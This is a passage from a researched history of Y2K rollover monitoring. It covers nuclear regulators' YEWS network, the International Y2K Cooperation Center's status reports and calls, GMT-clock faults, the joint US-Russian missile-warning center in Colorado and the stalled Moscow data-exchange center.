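Governments and companies around the world had arranged to get early news from New Zealand. Good told the Los Angeles Times, in *World Turns to New Zealand for Timely Answers*, that most of these links ran from industry to industry. For example, American telephone companies had a link with their New Zealand counterparts, and electric utilities had one with the people monitoring the country's power.

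An earlier failure shows why they did not wait for the government's reports. In 1996, computers at the Comalco aluminum smelter in New Zealand shut down because they could not handle the leap year. Two hours later, an identical plant in Hobart, Australia, failed in the same way, as Clare Pinder, the director of the Readiness Commission, recalled in Reuters' *Website to detail world's progress into Year 2000*. Hobart is two hours behind New Zealand, so both plants failed at the same local time. A warning from New Zealand that named the equipment could have given engineers in Hobart time to reset their clocks or prepare for a shutdown.

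A national center could easily have missed the importance of the first failure, because it would have recorded that one factory had stopped while power, water and telephones were all normal. The stoppage mattered a great deal to one plant in Australia, though very little to most governments. The smelter's owners and suppliers were far more likely than an emergency ministry to know where else the same computers were in use.

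Some companies could do this by themselves. Maclean's reported that TD Bank Financial Group, in Toronto, planned to have employees in Melbourne and Sydney try their bank cards soon after midnight there, while staff in Toronto watched for the transactions on Canadian computers. If none arrived, the bank would know something was wrong without waiting for a customer to notice.

The American telecommunications industry also had a center that could help with repairs, the NCC, which passed telephone companies' reports to the ICC and watched for outages around the world. *NS/EP Telecom News* (2000), published by the NCC's parent body, the National Communications System, describes NCC teams working shifts of 8 to 12 hours, ready to alert the government and coordinate restoration with the companies. The NCC could do this because the companies that owned the networks were already part of it.

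### The nuclear regulators' exchange

Nuclear regulators built a more formal network, called YEWS. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, started it, and the Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), a body of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), then organized it internationally. The NEA called it the Y2K Emergency Warning System (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, 1999). *Year 2000 Readiness of Nuclear Power Plants* (Miraglia, 1999) uses the NRC's name, the Y2K Early Warning System. The NRC's name was more accurate, since the NEA said that YEWS was not for emergency notification.

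YEWS was a secure website for regulators and plant operators. Each country would enter whether the date change had affected its nuclear plants, whether the local power grid was stable and whether telecommunications were working. Grid stability mattered because a reactor needs outside power for its normal cooling and falls back on diesel generators without it. Countries could report faults that had no radiological consequences. They could also report that nothing had happened, which set YEWS apart from other reporting systems, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency. Participation was free and voluntary, and the information was meant to be close to real time.

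By early November 1999, 25 countries had named more than 200 contacts, and 13 countries had sent sample reports in a test on 15 October. The members included Austria, Denmark and Ireland, which had no nuclear power plants but had neighbors that did. Russia and Ukraine, which together had 45 plants, had not joined. *Y2K Computing Challenge* (Willemssen and Rhodes 1999) cited a US intelligence official who considered both countries particularly vulnerable because they had started repairs late and lacked resources. Shortly before the rollover, John Howard reported that 33 of the 34 countries with nuclear power had joined, though joining did not oblige them to report promptly or in detail.

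The NRC planned to have a small team of specialists watch foreign reactors from noon Eastern time on New Year's Eve. Travers (1999) explained in *Agency Contingency Plans for the Year 2000 Computer Problem* that the team would look for problems that could affect safety at American plants and warn those that had not yet reached midnight. The NRC would also pass the information to the Energy and State departments, which both reported to the ICC. A larger response team would arrive at 10 p.m.

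The planned noon start was rather late for a team meant to use the time difference, because some of the most useful reports could have arrived before then. Japan, with 53 plants, and South Korea would already have been in the new year for two hours. At 12:02 a.m. in Japan, 10:02 a.m. in Washington, an alarm sounded at the Onagawa plant when a scheduled transfer of monitoring data failed to arrive. The problem cleared itself ten minutes later, and the NRC had engineers on duty at all hours, so the timing did no evident harm.

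The fault at Fukushima Number 2 shows how useful such a network could be. At 8:58 a.m. on 1 January, operators lost the display showing the positions of the control rods, which regulate the reactor. They could still find the positions with another computer. At 11:15, engineers discovered that a clock on the display's control board was set to 6 February 2036. They reset it, and the display returned to normal at 2:12 p.m. It was 9:15 p.m. in Washington when they found the error, so East Coast plants could have had almost three hours before midnight to check for similar boards.

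The failure occurred at 11:58 p.m. Greenwich Mean Time on 31 December. That would fit a clock that kept GMT and ran slightly fast, although TEPCO was still investigating the cause when Computerworld reported the fault. Anyone who had stopped watching soon after midnight in Japan would have missed it. Travers had asked the NRC's team to prepare for the reverse case, in which chips in American plants followed an earlier time zone and failed before local midnight.

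Computerworld's *U.S. Officials Cautious, Upbeat on Y2K Prospects* (2000) reports that by late evening in Washington, US officials were telling reporters about a malfunction at a Japanese nuclear plant that had not endangered safety. The news had therefore reached them before midnight on the East Coast, though not necessarily through YEWS, since the Japanese authorities also announced faults publicly.

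A plant manager who had the news still needed technical details. Miraglia described YEWS entries about the condition of plants, grids and telephones, but did not mention the maker or model of a failed part. Without those details, NRC specialists could have used YEWS to find out whom to call and why, but they would have had to telephone Japan to learn whether an American plant used the same board.

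The network also depended on how willing each country was to report small faults. The European Atomic Forum, an industry association, counted 16 computer glitches at nuclear plants worldwide, most of them in monitoring systems and data transfers. Modern Power Systems reported that seven were in the United States, five in Japan, and two each in Spain and Britain. None were in France, which had 58 plants. French plants may have been better prepared or used different equipment, or their operators may have ignored the kind of fault that Japanese operators had to report. The NRC had planned to have an inspector at every American plant.

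YEWS had other limitations that came from its design. It covered power grids and telecommunications because reactors needed them, but it would not have shown a failure in hospitals or banks unless that failure affected a nuclear plant. Access was restricted for security reasons, so operators of a chemical factory that used the same controller as a reactor could not look up the fault. And because the system ran over the internet, a telecommunications failure could have prevented the affected country from reporting it. National centers were better placed to notice such failures because they received reports from many sectors.

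### Airlines and airports

Aviation also needed news from abroad, because an aircraft could land at an airport whose systems had failed even if those at its departure airport worked. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, and the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, were the natural organizations to collect it. Bosch's *The Y2K Issue and Implications for Future International Cooperation* names ICAO among the international organizations that cooperated to monitor the rollover. Its abstract does not describe a reporting form or membership list like those of YEWS, so ICAO's role is harder to judge.

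Individual airlines' plans better illustrate what an aviation watch could monitor. Canadian Airlines expected to have two aircraft flying to Asia and one to Europe at midnight. Ric Bentkowski, who ran its Y2K program, planned to spend the night at the company's operations center in Calgary, receiving information by satellite about airlines and airports around the world. Air New Zealand had six aircraft operating around the world during the rollover and reported no problems. A report from an airport where one of his aircraft was due to land would have helped Bentkowski more than Canada's national center, which mapped domestic failures.

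Airports also used some of the same equipment, but a brief report of a problem at one could mislead managers at another. Koskinen later explained in NS/EP Telecom News why some airports had found a Y2K problem with their runway lights. The chips in the lights did not depend on the date, but they were connected to a control system that did. A manager who heard only that another airport's runway lights had failed might have tested the lights but not the control system.

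## How countries reported to one another as midnight moved west

Airlines, nuclear regulators and telephone companies had their own channels for news from abroad about the equipment they used. Governments also wanted to know whether other countries' power, telephones and banks were working, and most shared this information through the International Y2K Cooperation Center. The center ran a public website where each country posted its own status, held conference calls for national coordinators, and kept in touch with donors who could send help. Reuters reported that the center's budget was $1 million, about a fiftieth of the cost of the U.S. Information Coordination Center.

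### Neither the UN nor the World Bank

The coordinators who met at the UN in December 1998 wanted an office to connect the many separate Y2K efforts. In February 1999, the UN's Working Group on Informatics placed the International Y2K Cooperation Center (IYCC) under its auspices. The World Bank provided money, and several governments contributed in kind. But the IYCC wrote in its final report that it was "never an official arm of either the U.N. or the Bank."

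Because of this status, the IYCC's director, Bruce McConnell, and his staff could deal directly with each government's coordinator. They had the standing of the two institutions without the delays they expected from formal membership of either. The office opened about two months after the meeting that called for it. By late 1999, people working on Y2K had adopted a practice they called "pushing on any open door", which meant asking an institution for help once and going elsewhere if it showed little interest.

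Informality also limited the influence of politics. Countries cooperated on monitoring during the conflicts in Kosovo and Kashmir, which Bosch says might otherwise have made cooperation at this level impossible. When the coordinators met again in June 1999, they heard the national and regional reports in closed session so they could speak frankly, according to the United Nations' *Second Global Meeting of National Y2K Coordinators Begins at Headquarters* (1999). McConnell's goals for that meeting included preparing for "event management", or dealing with whatever happened at the rollover.

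The IYCC had very little authority. It could ask a country to report, but it could not compel an answer or send inspectors to check one. It also could not commit other institutions' money. Spending had to go through formal channels, and the IYCC found that institutions varied greatly in how quickly they could act.

Reporting between countries relied on personal contact, and by New Year's Eve an official with a question about another country was likely to know whom to ask. The World Bank helped coordinators attend regional meetings, according to *Koskinen Remarks to APEC Y2K Symposium*. The IYCC counted 45 conferences in eight regions, and about every ten days it sent a bulletin to more than 400 correspondents. At one regional meeting, 22 Asian coordinators agreed to keep sharing information with each other and with the IYCC, according to The Japan Times' *Asian Y2K experts conclude confab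 with vigilance vow* (1999).

The IYCC gave two main reasons for this degree of cooperation. Every country faced the same threat, and a country that had repaired its own systems could still suffer if a neighbor had not. The fixed deadline made the threat urgent. This explanation comes from the people who ran the program, but it is plausible. It suggests that an office with so little authority could succeed only while its members had strong reasons of their own to report.

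### Posting to Global Status Watch

National coordinators submitted the reports to Global Status Watch, the IYCC's status website. They collected news at home through existing channels, such as faxed incident reports in New Zealand or compulsory ones in Japan, and then filled in a standard form, sector by sector. Willemssen listed energy, telecommunications, water and government services among the sectors. In September 1999, the IYCC had told Reuters that it would also cover financial services and air, land and sea transport.

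For each sector, the coordinator chose one of three ratings like those in the ICRS. The coordinator was also supposed to report events whatever their cause, as in the ICRS. The IYCC planned to show each country's ratings publicly online as colors. McConnell hoped this would prevent panic and rumors. "In the absence of information, markets will assume the worst," he told Reuters.

American officials were more guarded with their own information about other countries. On the morning of 31 December, in a briefing broadcast by Minnesota Public Radio (1999), Under Secretary of State Thomas Pickering told reporters that the United States would not release this information country by country unless circumstances warranted. He then named several places where the first reports were good, including Australia, Fiji, Japan and New Zealand. Governments rated themselves on Global Status Watch, but a bad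 rating published by Washington, based on its embassies' reports, could have started a diplomatic quarrel as well as a bank run.

An ICC contractor built and operated the system, so the ICC's staff could read a report from Chile much as they read one from Ohio. It also meant that an international body depended on one government's contractor, although the steering committee had tried to keep the effort from looking American. That dependence does not seem to have discouraged many countries from taking part.

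By 6 p.m. in Washington on 31 December, 36 countries had reported, according to *World Checking In* (1999). Midnight had just reached central Europe, so most of the countries already in 2000 had not yet posted anything. On the morning of 3 January, McConnell announced "all green" reports from 135 countries, in a statement printed in International Information Programs' *McConnell on Global Effects of Y2K* (2000). The total rose to 142 on 4 January and eventually to 159, out of more than 170 countries with coordinators.

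The final figure is impressive for a voluntary system, but it is a poor measure of how much warning the site could have given. A utility manager in Washington who checked the site on New Year's Eve could easily have found no entry for the country they were looking for. By 4 January, only 74 of the 142 countries had posted or updated a report since returning to work. The other 68 reports still described the holiday weekend, when most offices were closed.

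Willemssen considered it a limitation that countries reported on themselves. But the IYCC argued that national coordinators had almost always predicted the outcome better than outsiders, because they would have to answer to the public if they were wrong. It also valued sources close to a problem. For example, the Finnish gas company, which depended completely on Russian gas, correctly dismissed outsiders' worries about the supply.

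Both arguments concern forecasts made before the rollover, and a coordinator who correctly predicted few failures might still have been slow to admit one. The IYCC also let the coordinators review the final draft of the report that praised their accuracy, although it used four independent reviewers as well.

### The coordinators' conference calls

The coordinators also spoke by telephone. *Y2K Situation in Japan Update* (2000), a page kept by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists five calls. In Washington time, the first three were at 3 p.m. and 11 p.m. on New Year's Eve and 7 a.m. on New Year's Day. The other two were early on the mornings of 3 and 4 January.

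If the page gives the times of the calls themselves, the first came nine hours after midnight in New Zealand, and the next two followed at eight-hour intervals. An engineer an hour from midnight could not wait that long for urgent news, which would have had to come through the website, a direct telephone call or one of the industry networks.

Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published notes of the last call. Coordinators from ten countries took part: Britain, Bulgaria, Chile, Iceland, Japan, Korea, Mexico, Morocco, the Netherlands and the United States. Representatives of the IYCC, the European Commission, the UN, the World Bank and the energy sector also joined. The group spent part of the call on a statement by the IYCC's steering committee, so the call was probably for the committee and its partners rather than for every coordinator.

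McConnell began by asking for "serious or interesting" problems, which invited people to mention faults too small to change a country's color. He then relayed reports of two outages from Global Status Watch. In Venezuela, a temperature gauge had failed at an aluminum facility, and staff were working manually. Rwanda's customs system had also failed, and officials expected to do without it until March.

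The others had little to add. Small companies in Morocco and Chile were having trouble with invoices, and some small businesses in Iceland had problems with their PCs. Korea had already ended its 24-hour operations, and Bulgaria was about to. The energy representative had heard of no problems from Asia and the Pacific. Mexico's coordinator was concerned that people had begun to call Y2K "much ado about nothing". The group discussed how to answer them, and the American coordinator said his office was asking businesses what would have happened without the repairs.

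Britain's coordinator mentioned a case in which the IYCC had done more than collect ratings. On Saturday, 1 January, someone in Scotland noticed that the automatic disinfection on a kidney dialysis machine from a Swedish-based manufacturer was not working properly. The fault could have let an infection pass from one patient to the next. An international health team led by Kate Priestly, of Britain's National Health Service, learned of the problem, and the IYCC alerted its contacts around the world.

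McConnell's statement dates that alert to 2 January, and the International Y2K Cooperation Center's *IY2KCC Summary Report on Y2K Glitches Experienced Worldwide* (2000) dates it to 3 January. The notification lag, the time between an event and when the people who need to act hear of it, was one or two days. A warning that late would be far too slow for a power failure, but it was useful to a hospital that had the same machine and had not yet noticed the fault. The Center had received no reports of injuries.

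On the 4 January call, the British coordinator said that the fault did not appear to be related to Y2K after all. The IYCC still included it in its report on Y2K glitches a month later. The confusion about the cause did not harm hospitals, which needed to know which machine to check, but it is more of a problem for anyone who uses the IYCC's list to count Y2K failures.

Before hanging up, the participants looked for a softer word than "relax" to describe their plan to scale back monitoring. The International Y2K Cooperation Center's *Statement of International Y2K Steering Committee* (2000) announced the same day that it was time to "reduce the level of monitoring". Several participants also wanted to keep the network of coordinators together to spread internet access rather than watch for failures. The World Bank's representative doubted that anyone would accept the proposal, because many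 similar programs already existed.

### Help from other countries

McConnell had warned in written testimony to the Senate's Y2K committee in the summer of 1999 that any emergency would be "widespread and simultaneous". Ordinary aid programs might not be enough, so the IYCC told countries to plan to rely on themselves, much as Koskinen's Council had told American states.

Advice was easier to share than equipment such as generators, because one expert could help several countries by telephone in a single night. The IYCC was setting up regional "help desks" for the rollover, and Australia and Japan had each identified experts in electricity generation who could talk engineers elsewhere through a repair.

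The IYCC had a network of donors that would step in if Y2K disruptions were more than a country could handle. It linked the G8 group of major powers and other donor countries with the UN's emergency coordinator, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. On 4 January, McConnell reported that the G8 countries were still standing by. In its statement, the steering committee offered help with significant disruptions in the developing world and added the United Nations Development Programme to the list of partners.

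Like the ICC, the IYCC separated information from response. It could tell donors where the trouble was, but it had no relief money of its own, so donors would have decided what to send. If several countries had asked for help at once, donors could have compared their ratings on Global Status Watch, though each country rated itself. No disruption was serious enough to test the network. The IYCC complained that some institutions were slow to approve spending, which suggests that getting the money released might have been the hardest part.

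### Eighteen hours' notice from New Zealand

New Zealand, on summer time, was 13 hours ahead of Greenwich Mean Time and Washington was five hours behind it, so New Zealand reached midnight 18 hours before Washington. New Zealand entered 2000 at 11 a.m. GMT on 31 December, which was 6 a.m. in Washington.

Reuters put New Zealand 17 hours ahead of Washington, but the Japanese ministry's time chart supports a difference of 18 hours, with Wellington four hours ahead of Tokyo and Washington 14 hours behind it. The Reuters article also put New Zealand 13 hours ahead of GMT. It appeared in September, when Washington was on daylight time and four hours behind GMT, so the reporter may have added 13 and four.

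In the table below, the times for Japan, Moscow and London come from the same chart, the time for eastern Australia from Pickering, and the time for Guam from Computerworld's *White House no big Y2K problems Asia yet* (2000).

| Place | Washington time at local midnight | Hours before Washington's midnight |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | 6 a.m. | 18 |
| Eastern Australia | 8 a.m. | 16 |
| Guam | 9 a.m. | 15 |
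| Japan | 10 a.m. | 14 |
| Moscow | 4 p.m. | 8 |
| London | 7 p.m. | 5 |

Suppose a date fault had stopped a controller at a New Zealand power station at midnight, and a utility in Ohio used the same model. Finding the cause and passing it on would have used up some of the utility's 18 hours. At Fukushima Number 2, engineers took two hours and 17 minutes to trace their display fault to a clock. If the New Zealand engineers had been as quick and had called the manufacturer immediately, the news could have reached Ohio by about 8:30 a.m., with more than 15 hours left before midnight.

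The utility could then have looked up the controller in its equipment inventory. Many organizations had made their first complete inventory because of Y2K. Engineers could have tested a spare unit by setting its clock forward and called in extra staff to run the plant by hand. They might also have set the controller's clock back. In Kazakhstan, a government building's control system for elevators and air conditioning worked normally again after someone reset its date to 1999.

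The IYCC's list of faults suggests that 18 hours was long enough for a reset or a switch to manual operation, but often too short to replace a system. A refinery at Port Harcourt in Nigeria fixed a fault in its maintenance and materials system within three hours, and Spain's Zorita nuclear plant fixed its access controls in two. But police in Hong Kong took up to ten days to fix 18 breath-testing instruments, and Rwanda expected to wait two months for a new customs system.

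Companies prepared to use the hours between the first midnight and their own. The Los Angeles Times reported that suppliers of critical computer components, especially Japanese suppliers, sent technicians to New Zealand to monitor their equipment and report home. American companies were watching oil and gas facilities in Australia and eastern Russia, Pickering said. Hannan (1999) told colleagues in an e-mail that Internet network operators had moved the start of their conference call to 3 a.m. Eastern time, three hours before the first midnight.

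Bob LaRue ran the Y2K program at Pacific Gas & Electric, a California utility 21 hours behind New Zealand. He said the utility industry had chosen New Zealand, Australia, Israel, South Africa and Britain as its early-warning sites because they had prepared in much the same way as the United States. A failure in a country that had made few repairs would not have helped him predict whether his own repaired systems would fail. By the same reasoning, an uneventful night in New Zealand was good news only for utilities that had prepared as carefully.

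Some faults would also have taken longer than 18 hours to appear. Koskinen warned at the 31 December briefing that power and telephone service in developing countries might worsen gradually over two or three days instead of stopping suddenly.

New Zealand reached midnight before the United States, but its banks and exchanges would stay closed for the holidays until 5 January. American markets would open on Monday, 3 January, so New Zealand could learn from the United States about banking faults that appeared only on the first business day.

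### Systems that kept Greenwich Mean Time

New Zealand's early midnight gave no warning about systems that kept GMT, because these changed date at the same moment everywhere, at 7 p.m. on New Year's Eve in Washington and 1 p.m. on New Year's Day in Wellington. If the controller in the New Zealand power station had kept GMT, it would have run normally through local midnight and for 13 hours afterward, so the reassuring statements from Wellington in the first minutes of the year could not have covered it. If it had then failed, a controller in Ohio that also kept GMT would have failed at the same time.

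A device of the same model in Ohio that followed local time would still have had five hours before its own rollover. Diagnosis would have used more than two of those hours if it took as long as at Fukushima. To use the remaining time, the utility had to know not only the make and model of each device but also which clock it followed.

McConnell's worry about simultaneous emergencies applied most strongly to GMT systems. Australian experts on an IYCC help desk might have been dealing with the same fault at home when another country called. Utilities had to rely on testing these systems before the rollover and having staff ready at 7 p.m. to take over by hand.

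## The joint US–Russian missile-warning center in Colorado

A false report of a nuclear attack would have left a government only minutes to react, whereas a utility could use several hours' notice of a fault. For the rollover, the United States and Russia therefore stationed military officers together at Peterson Air Force Base in Colorado Springs to check any apparent missile launch. Their Center for Year 2000 Strategic Stability was open from 30 December 1999 to 15 January 2000.

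### False launches and dark screens

According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Russia Watch Skies, Side by Side*, experts worried that a Y2K failure in a satellite, a radar or supporting electronics could falsely indicate a missile launch. Leaders on either side would then have had 6 to 10 minutes to decide whether to retaliate. Few experts thought that the date change could launch a missile.

Bruce Blair, a Brookings Institution analyst who had served in an American missile silo, told the Washington Times that Russia's main option was "launch on warning", which means firing before the enemy's missiles land. He estimated that Russia could fire about 2,000 weapons at the United States at a moment's notice. Peter Pry, who worked for the House Armed Services Committee, thought people had exaggerated the Y2K danger. But he worried that if a Russian warning radar failed, the generals might wonder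 whether an attack had begun.

American officers had already been through one such alarm. Shortly before 9 a.m. on 9 November 1979, computers at three command posts showed a massive Soviet nuclear strike. One of the posts was inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, where the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) watches for missiles. Missile crews received a preliminary warning, and at least ten fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president aboard. Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* recounts that someone had mistakenly loaded a realistic training tape into the warning computer.

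Officers canceled the alert within minutes. They had checked the raw data from the satellites that detect the heat of missile engines and contacted the radars around the country, and neither showed an attack. Warning systems normally look for a launch on both satellites and radar, which screens out errors in either one. *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, a RAND Corporation paper by Barrett, points out that this does not stop false alarms that arise elsewhere, such as in the computers that handle the data. A date fault could easily have appeared in those computers too.

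Officers in Moscow would have found it harder to make the same check, because they might have had no second sensor to consult if they doubted an alarm. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes large gaps in Russia's warning network. Russia had lost an important radar station in Latvia, and most of its satellites that watched the American missile fields had failed or were near the end of their lives. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that the satellites could work for at most 17 hours a day.

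The Pentagon said publicly that it was not worried. Peter Verga, a Pentagon official, thought that if a Russian radar failed, the cause would probably be a power cut rather than a fault in the warning system. His view was reasonable, though a power cut would also have left the screen blank.

### The agreement and the war over Kosovo

Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed in September 1998 to create a permanent joint warning center in Russia. It could not be ready by the end of 1999, so American officials proposed a temporary one in Colorado, and Russia accepted in February 1999. *Russia, U.S. to Set Up Joint Early Warning Center* (Garamone, 1999) reported that the Russians had talked of supplying their own warning data. Edward Warner, the Pentagon official who announced the plan, said the center could go ahead without that data.

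The talks stopped that spring because of the Kosovo war. After NATO began bombing Yugoslavia in March, Russia withdrew from the project as part of a wider freeze on military contacts with the NATO countries involved. The Jamestown Foundation's *Joint Russian-U.S. Military Effort Reflects Ongoing Tensions* says that Russia returned in late summer only after considerable American prodding. The two sides had also struggled to agree on what to reveal to each other, but all accounts of the break connect it with the bombing.

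Defense ministers William Cohen and Igor Sergeyev signed the agreement in Moscow on 13 September, just over 15 weeks before the center opened. According to *US and Russia Will Share Early Warning Missile Launch Data* (Kozaryn, 1999), Cohen promised to tell the Russians about other events that might cause alarm, such as airspace violations.

### How the crews would check a launch

The center cost $4.5 million and occupied part of an ordinary office building just inside the base's gates. Crews of three American officers, three Russian officers and two American military translators worked eight-hour shifts around the clock. Nineteen Russian officers were there over the New Year. *150 Seconds from Armageddon* (Crawshaw, 1999) reported that the Americans banned alcohol and planned to search the Russians' bags for it.

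Data came from American satellites and radars through NORAD, whose staff processed it inside Cheyenne Mountain, about 12 miles away. A missile would appear as a dot on a world map. An officer could double-click the dot to see the missile's type, its speed, the areas it might hit and how many minutes remained.

If the map showed a launch, the American and Russian officers would consult each other and then pass their findings to Moscow over a secure, dedicated telephone line. The check could also start in Russia. If a warning computer near Moscow had shown missiles rising from Montana, an officer there could have called the Russians in Colorado, who would have looked at the map, questioned the Americans beside them and called back. All of this had to take much less than ten minutes to affect the decision.

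The telephone line was as important as the map. Crawshaw reported that a recent check had found problems with six of seven existing direct lines between the two countries. Technicians repaired the lines and added backups before the rollover.

The two governments had agreed to share only seven facts about a launch:

- the time of liftoff
- the starting point
- the direction of flight
- the time of impact
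- the place of impact
- the type of booster
- whether there was one missile or several

Russian officers could not work inside Cheyenne Mountain or see the raw data behind the information they were given, so they had to trust NORAD's conclusions. This was a limitation because American officers had used raw data to recognize that the 1979 alarm was false.

Russia supplied no electronic data, although its officers could pass on information by voice. American officials had originally wanted data from both countries. One of them told the Los Angeles Times that the Russians did not want to reveal the strengths and weaknesses of their system (*U.S., Russia to Jointly Staff Missile Center*).

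### Three Scuds and no incidents

Before midnight on 31 December, Russian forces fired three short-range Scud missiles into Chechnya, the breakaway republic where Russia was at war. American satellites detected the launches, and the crews at the center saw them. But the center had to deal only with missiles that traveled 500 kilometers or more, and the Scuds flew much less than that. An unnamed American defense official said that seeing such launches had become routine.

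Because of the limit, the crews did not have to consult Moscow each time Russia fired a short-range missile in Chechnya, but officials still had to explain the launch in public. Nextgov's *Koskinen says U.S. all clear for now; Russian scud a Y2K dud* (1999), which mentioned only one missile, reported that officials at the Pentagon and at the Information Coordination Center in Washington stressed that it had nothing to do with Y2K.

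On 1 January, Verga told reporters there was "nothing to report from Colorado Springs". The center had handled no incident that met its criteria, and the telephone lines to Russia had worked normally, according to the Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing* (2000). The biggest surprise for the officers was apparently Yeltsin's resignation on New Year's Eve.

Shortly after midnight GMT that night, a date fault left an American military ground station unable to process information from intelligence satellites, and it took two to three hours to get a backup working. John Hamre, the deputy defense secretary, said the early-warning satellites had worked throughout. But the Pentagon had checked all its systems and missed this fault, which made the fear of a screen going dark in Russia seem less far-fetched.

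### Whose data to believe

Because the United States supplied all the data, Moscow might have had to choose between trusting its own screens and trusting data from the country it suspected of attacking. Forden argued that Russia would never believe the United States would share launch reports during a real American attack. This is a serious objection, because if the map in Colorado would have been empty even during an American attack, Moscow could not have used an empty map to rule one out.

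Russia would have found the data easier to believe if it could check part of it. If a Russian radar had picked up a single unidentified rocket, the crew in Colorado could have told Moscow where it had taken off and where it would probably land. The radar operators could then have compared this with the path they were tracking. The United States would also have had less reason to hide a missile fired by another country than one of its own. The center was therefore better suited to explaining a real launch than to disproving a false alarm, which was what people feared most.

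Russian data would have helped the Americans too. If Russian screens in the same room had shown a false attack, American officers would have known at once that Moscow might be about to retaliate, and could have told their commanders. In Colorado, they would have found out only if someone in Russia telephoned, and without a call they could not be sure that there was no false alarm. Rivals who report other dangers to each other have the same difficulty interpreting silence, and this might include the United States and China if they use the channel for AI incidents that the United States announced in September 2026.

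Blair called the center "just a Band-Aid" that drew attention away from the decay of Russia's control over its arsenal. The United States could instead have paid to launch seven warning satellites that Russia had built but left on the ground. Forden and colleagues cite a CBO estimate of about $200 million for the launches, roughly 44 times the cost of the center. The satellites would have given Russian officers a second source that they had no reason to distrust, but the two governments could hardly have arranged the launches in the 15 weeks they had left.

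### The Moscow center that stalled

On 4 June 2000, Clinton and Russia's new president, Vladimir Putin, signed an agreement to build the permanent center, named the Joint Data Exchange Center (JDEC), in Moscow. Nextgov's *U.S., Russia launch joint missile-warning center* (2000) reported that it would cost $7 million, occupy a renovated schoolhouse and be modeled on the Colorado center. Builders were due to finish by June 2001.

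The JDEC would have removed the main weakness of the Colorado center, because both countries would have supplied data. Sixteen Americans and 17 Russians would have staffed it around the clock in shifts for ten years. Each country's data would have appeared on its own display, beside the other's, within about a minute of being collected.

In the White House's *Press Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Early Warning System Agreement*, a reporter asked why the two governments needed a building when they could send each other the data. An official answered that an officer with doubts could raise them face to face with people he or she knew from daily work, who could contact their own headquarters directly and settle the question within minutes.

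The exchange would grow in three phases. The two countries would begin with their own long-range and submarine-launched missiles and nearly all of their space launches. In the second phase, they would add their other ballistic missiles with a range of more than 1,500 kilometers or a peak altitude above 500 kilometers. In the third, they would add some missiles fired by other countries. Even then, neither side would see the other's raw data or learn which sensor had detected a launch.

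The agreement took effect at once but left two practical questions open. Under the White House's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2000), the governments still had to settle how taxes and customs duties would apply. They also had to agree on who would pay for accidental damage, and construction could not start until they did.

Eight years later, they were still arguing about both. A leaked cable, the State Department's *June 25, 2008 U.S.-Russia Joint Data Exchange Center (JDEC) Legal Experts Meeting* (2008), describes a day of talks in Moscow. The Americans wanted protection against claims for mishaps such as a parking-lot accident or a drunken visitor smashing the computers. The Russians provisionally agreed that the governments would not sue each other. But they refused to protect American contractors, who they said should buy insurance and be subject to Russian law. Their chief negotiator said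 his ministry could not justify an exemption before the Russian parliament.

The legal dispute kept construction from starting, but it probably does not fully explain the delay. Governments that badly wanted the center could have found a way to insure the construction. Forden reported that Russians familiar with the negotiations saw no military value in the JDEC, and some Russians suspected that the United States wanted to study weaknesses in their warning system. Even in 1999, the Russian side had been reluctant to have American officers in Moscow.

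Comparing the Colorado center with the one planned for Moscow gives only limited support to the idea that rivals will share warning data when both fear a false alarm. That fear helped bring Russia back to the talks within months of the Kosovo war. But Russia only had to send officers, since the United States provided the building and the data, and the rollover date was fixed. In Moscow, both countries would have had to reveal data from their own sensors, and they had no deadline.

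According to the National Academies, American negotiators later offered Russia a similar exchange, with centers in Moscow, near Brussels or both, as part of talks on missile defense in Europe. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Global Security Implications of Joint Missile Surveillance* described the JDEC as "potentially pathbreaking, yet currently non-operational". The agreement's ten-year term ended in June 2010 unless the two governments extended it, and neither appears to have announced that the center opened.

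## What the centers caught, missed and changed

The officers in Colorado had no missile launch to assess, but there were many small faults for the civilian centers to find. By the end of February 2000, the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem knew of hundreds of computer problems since the rollover, none of which had caused serious disruption. A report of a small fault was useful only if it reached other people in time for them to act on it. Four well-documented American failures give a rough idea of how often reports arrived in time.

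### Four failures and when people heard of them

| Failure | When it appeared (Washington time) | When others learned of it | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground station for spy satellites | 7 p.m., 31 December | The public at noon on 1 January; the ICC at an unknown time | Minor loss of intelligence, according to the Pentagon |
| Wind-shear alerts at eight sites | After 7 p.m., 31 December | Unknown | None known; alerts were off for up to 2 hours 12 minutes |
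| Medicare payments | 3 January | Medicare's managers on 3 January; the ICC at an unknown time | At least $50 million, one day late |
| Duplicate card charges | After 1 January | Financial regulators on 6 January | More than 470,000 duplicate transactions |

Willemssen described all four failures to Congress on 27 January. His GAO staff had watched the ICC at work over the rollover weekend, but his testimony does not record when the center learned of each failure, so it does not show whether the ICC heard about any of them before the people responsible had fixed them.

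After the date change, a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) system that warned of wind shear displayed an error and stopped at sites including Atlanta, Chicago, Denver and New York's LaGuardia. Wind shear is a sudden change in wind speed or direction, which is dangerous to aircraft near the ground. FAA staff restarted the system, which took five minutes at one site and more than two hours at another. There was no backup, so severe weather that evening could have affected flights. Ten minutes after the same date change, a contractor's weather display began sending data marked 2010. It rejected information from the National Weather Service, and 13 stations that advise pilots did not get proper updates. The contractor reloaded the software within ten minutes, and service was normal after about two hours.

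The satellite station and both FAA systems failed around midnight GMT, so New Zealand's uneventful local midnight had given no warning of these failures. The operators noticed the faults themselves, and at the quickest site the alerts were working again before the ICC could have done much in response to a report.

The financial faults took longer to surface. Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older Americans, paid hospitals through contractors. A bank that handled transfers for six of these contractors could not receive their transactions electronically, so they sent diskettes by overnight mail until the bank fixed its software on 6 January. Some health care providers submitted claims dated 1900 or 2099. One contractor received about 11,000 such claims in the first two weeks of January, and ICRS reporting ended halfway through that period.

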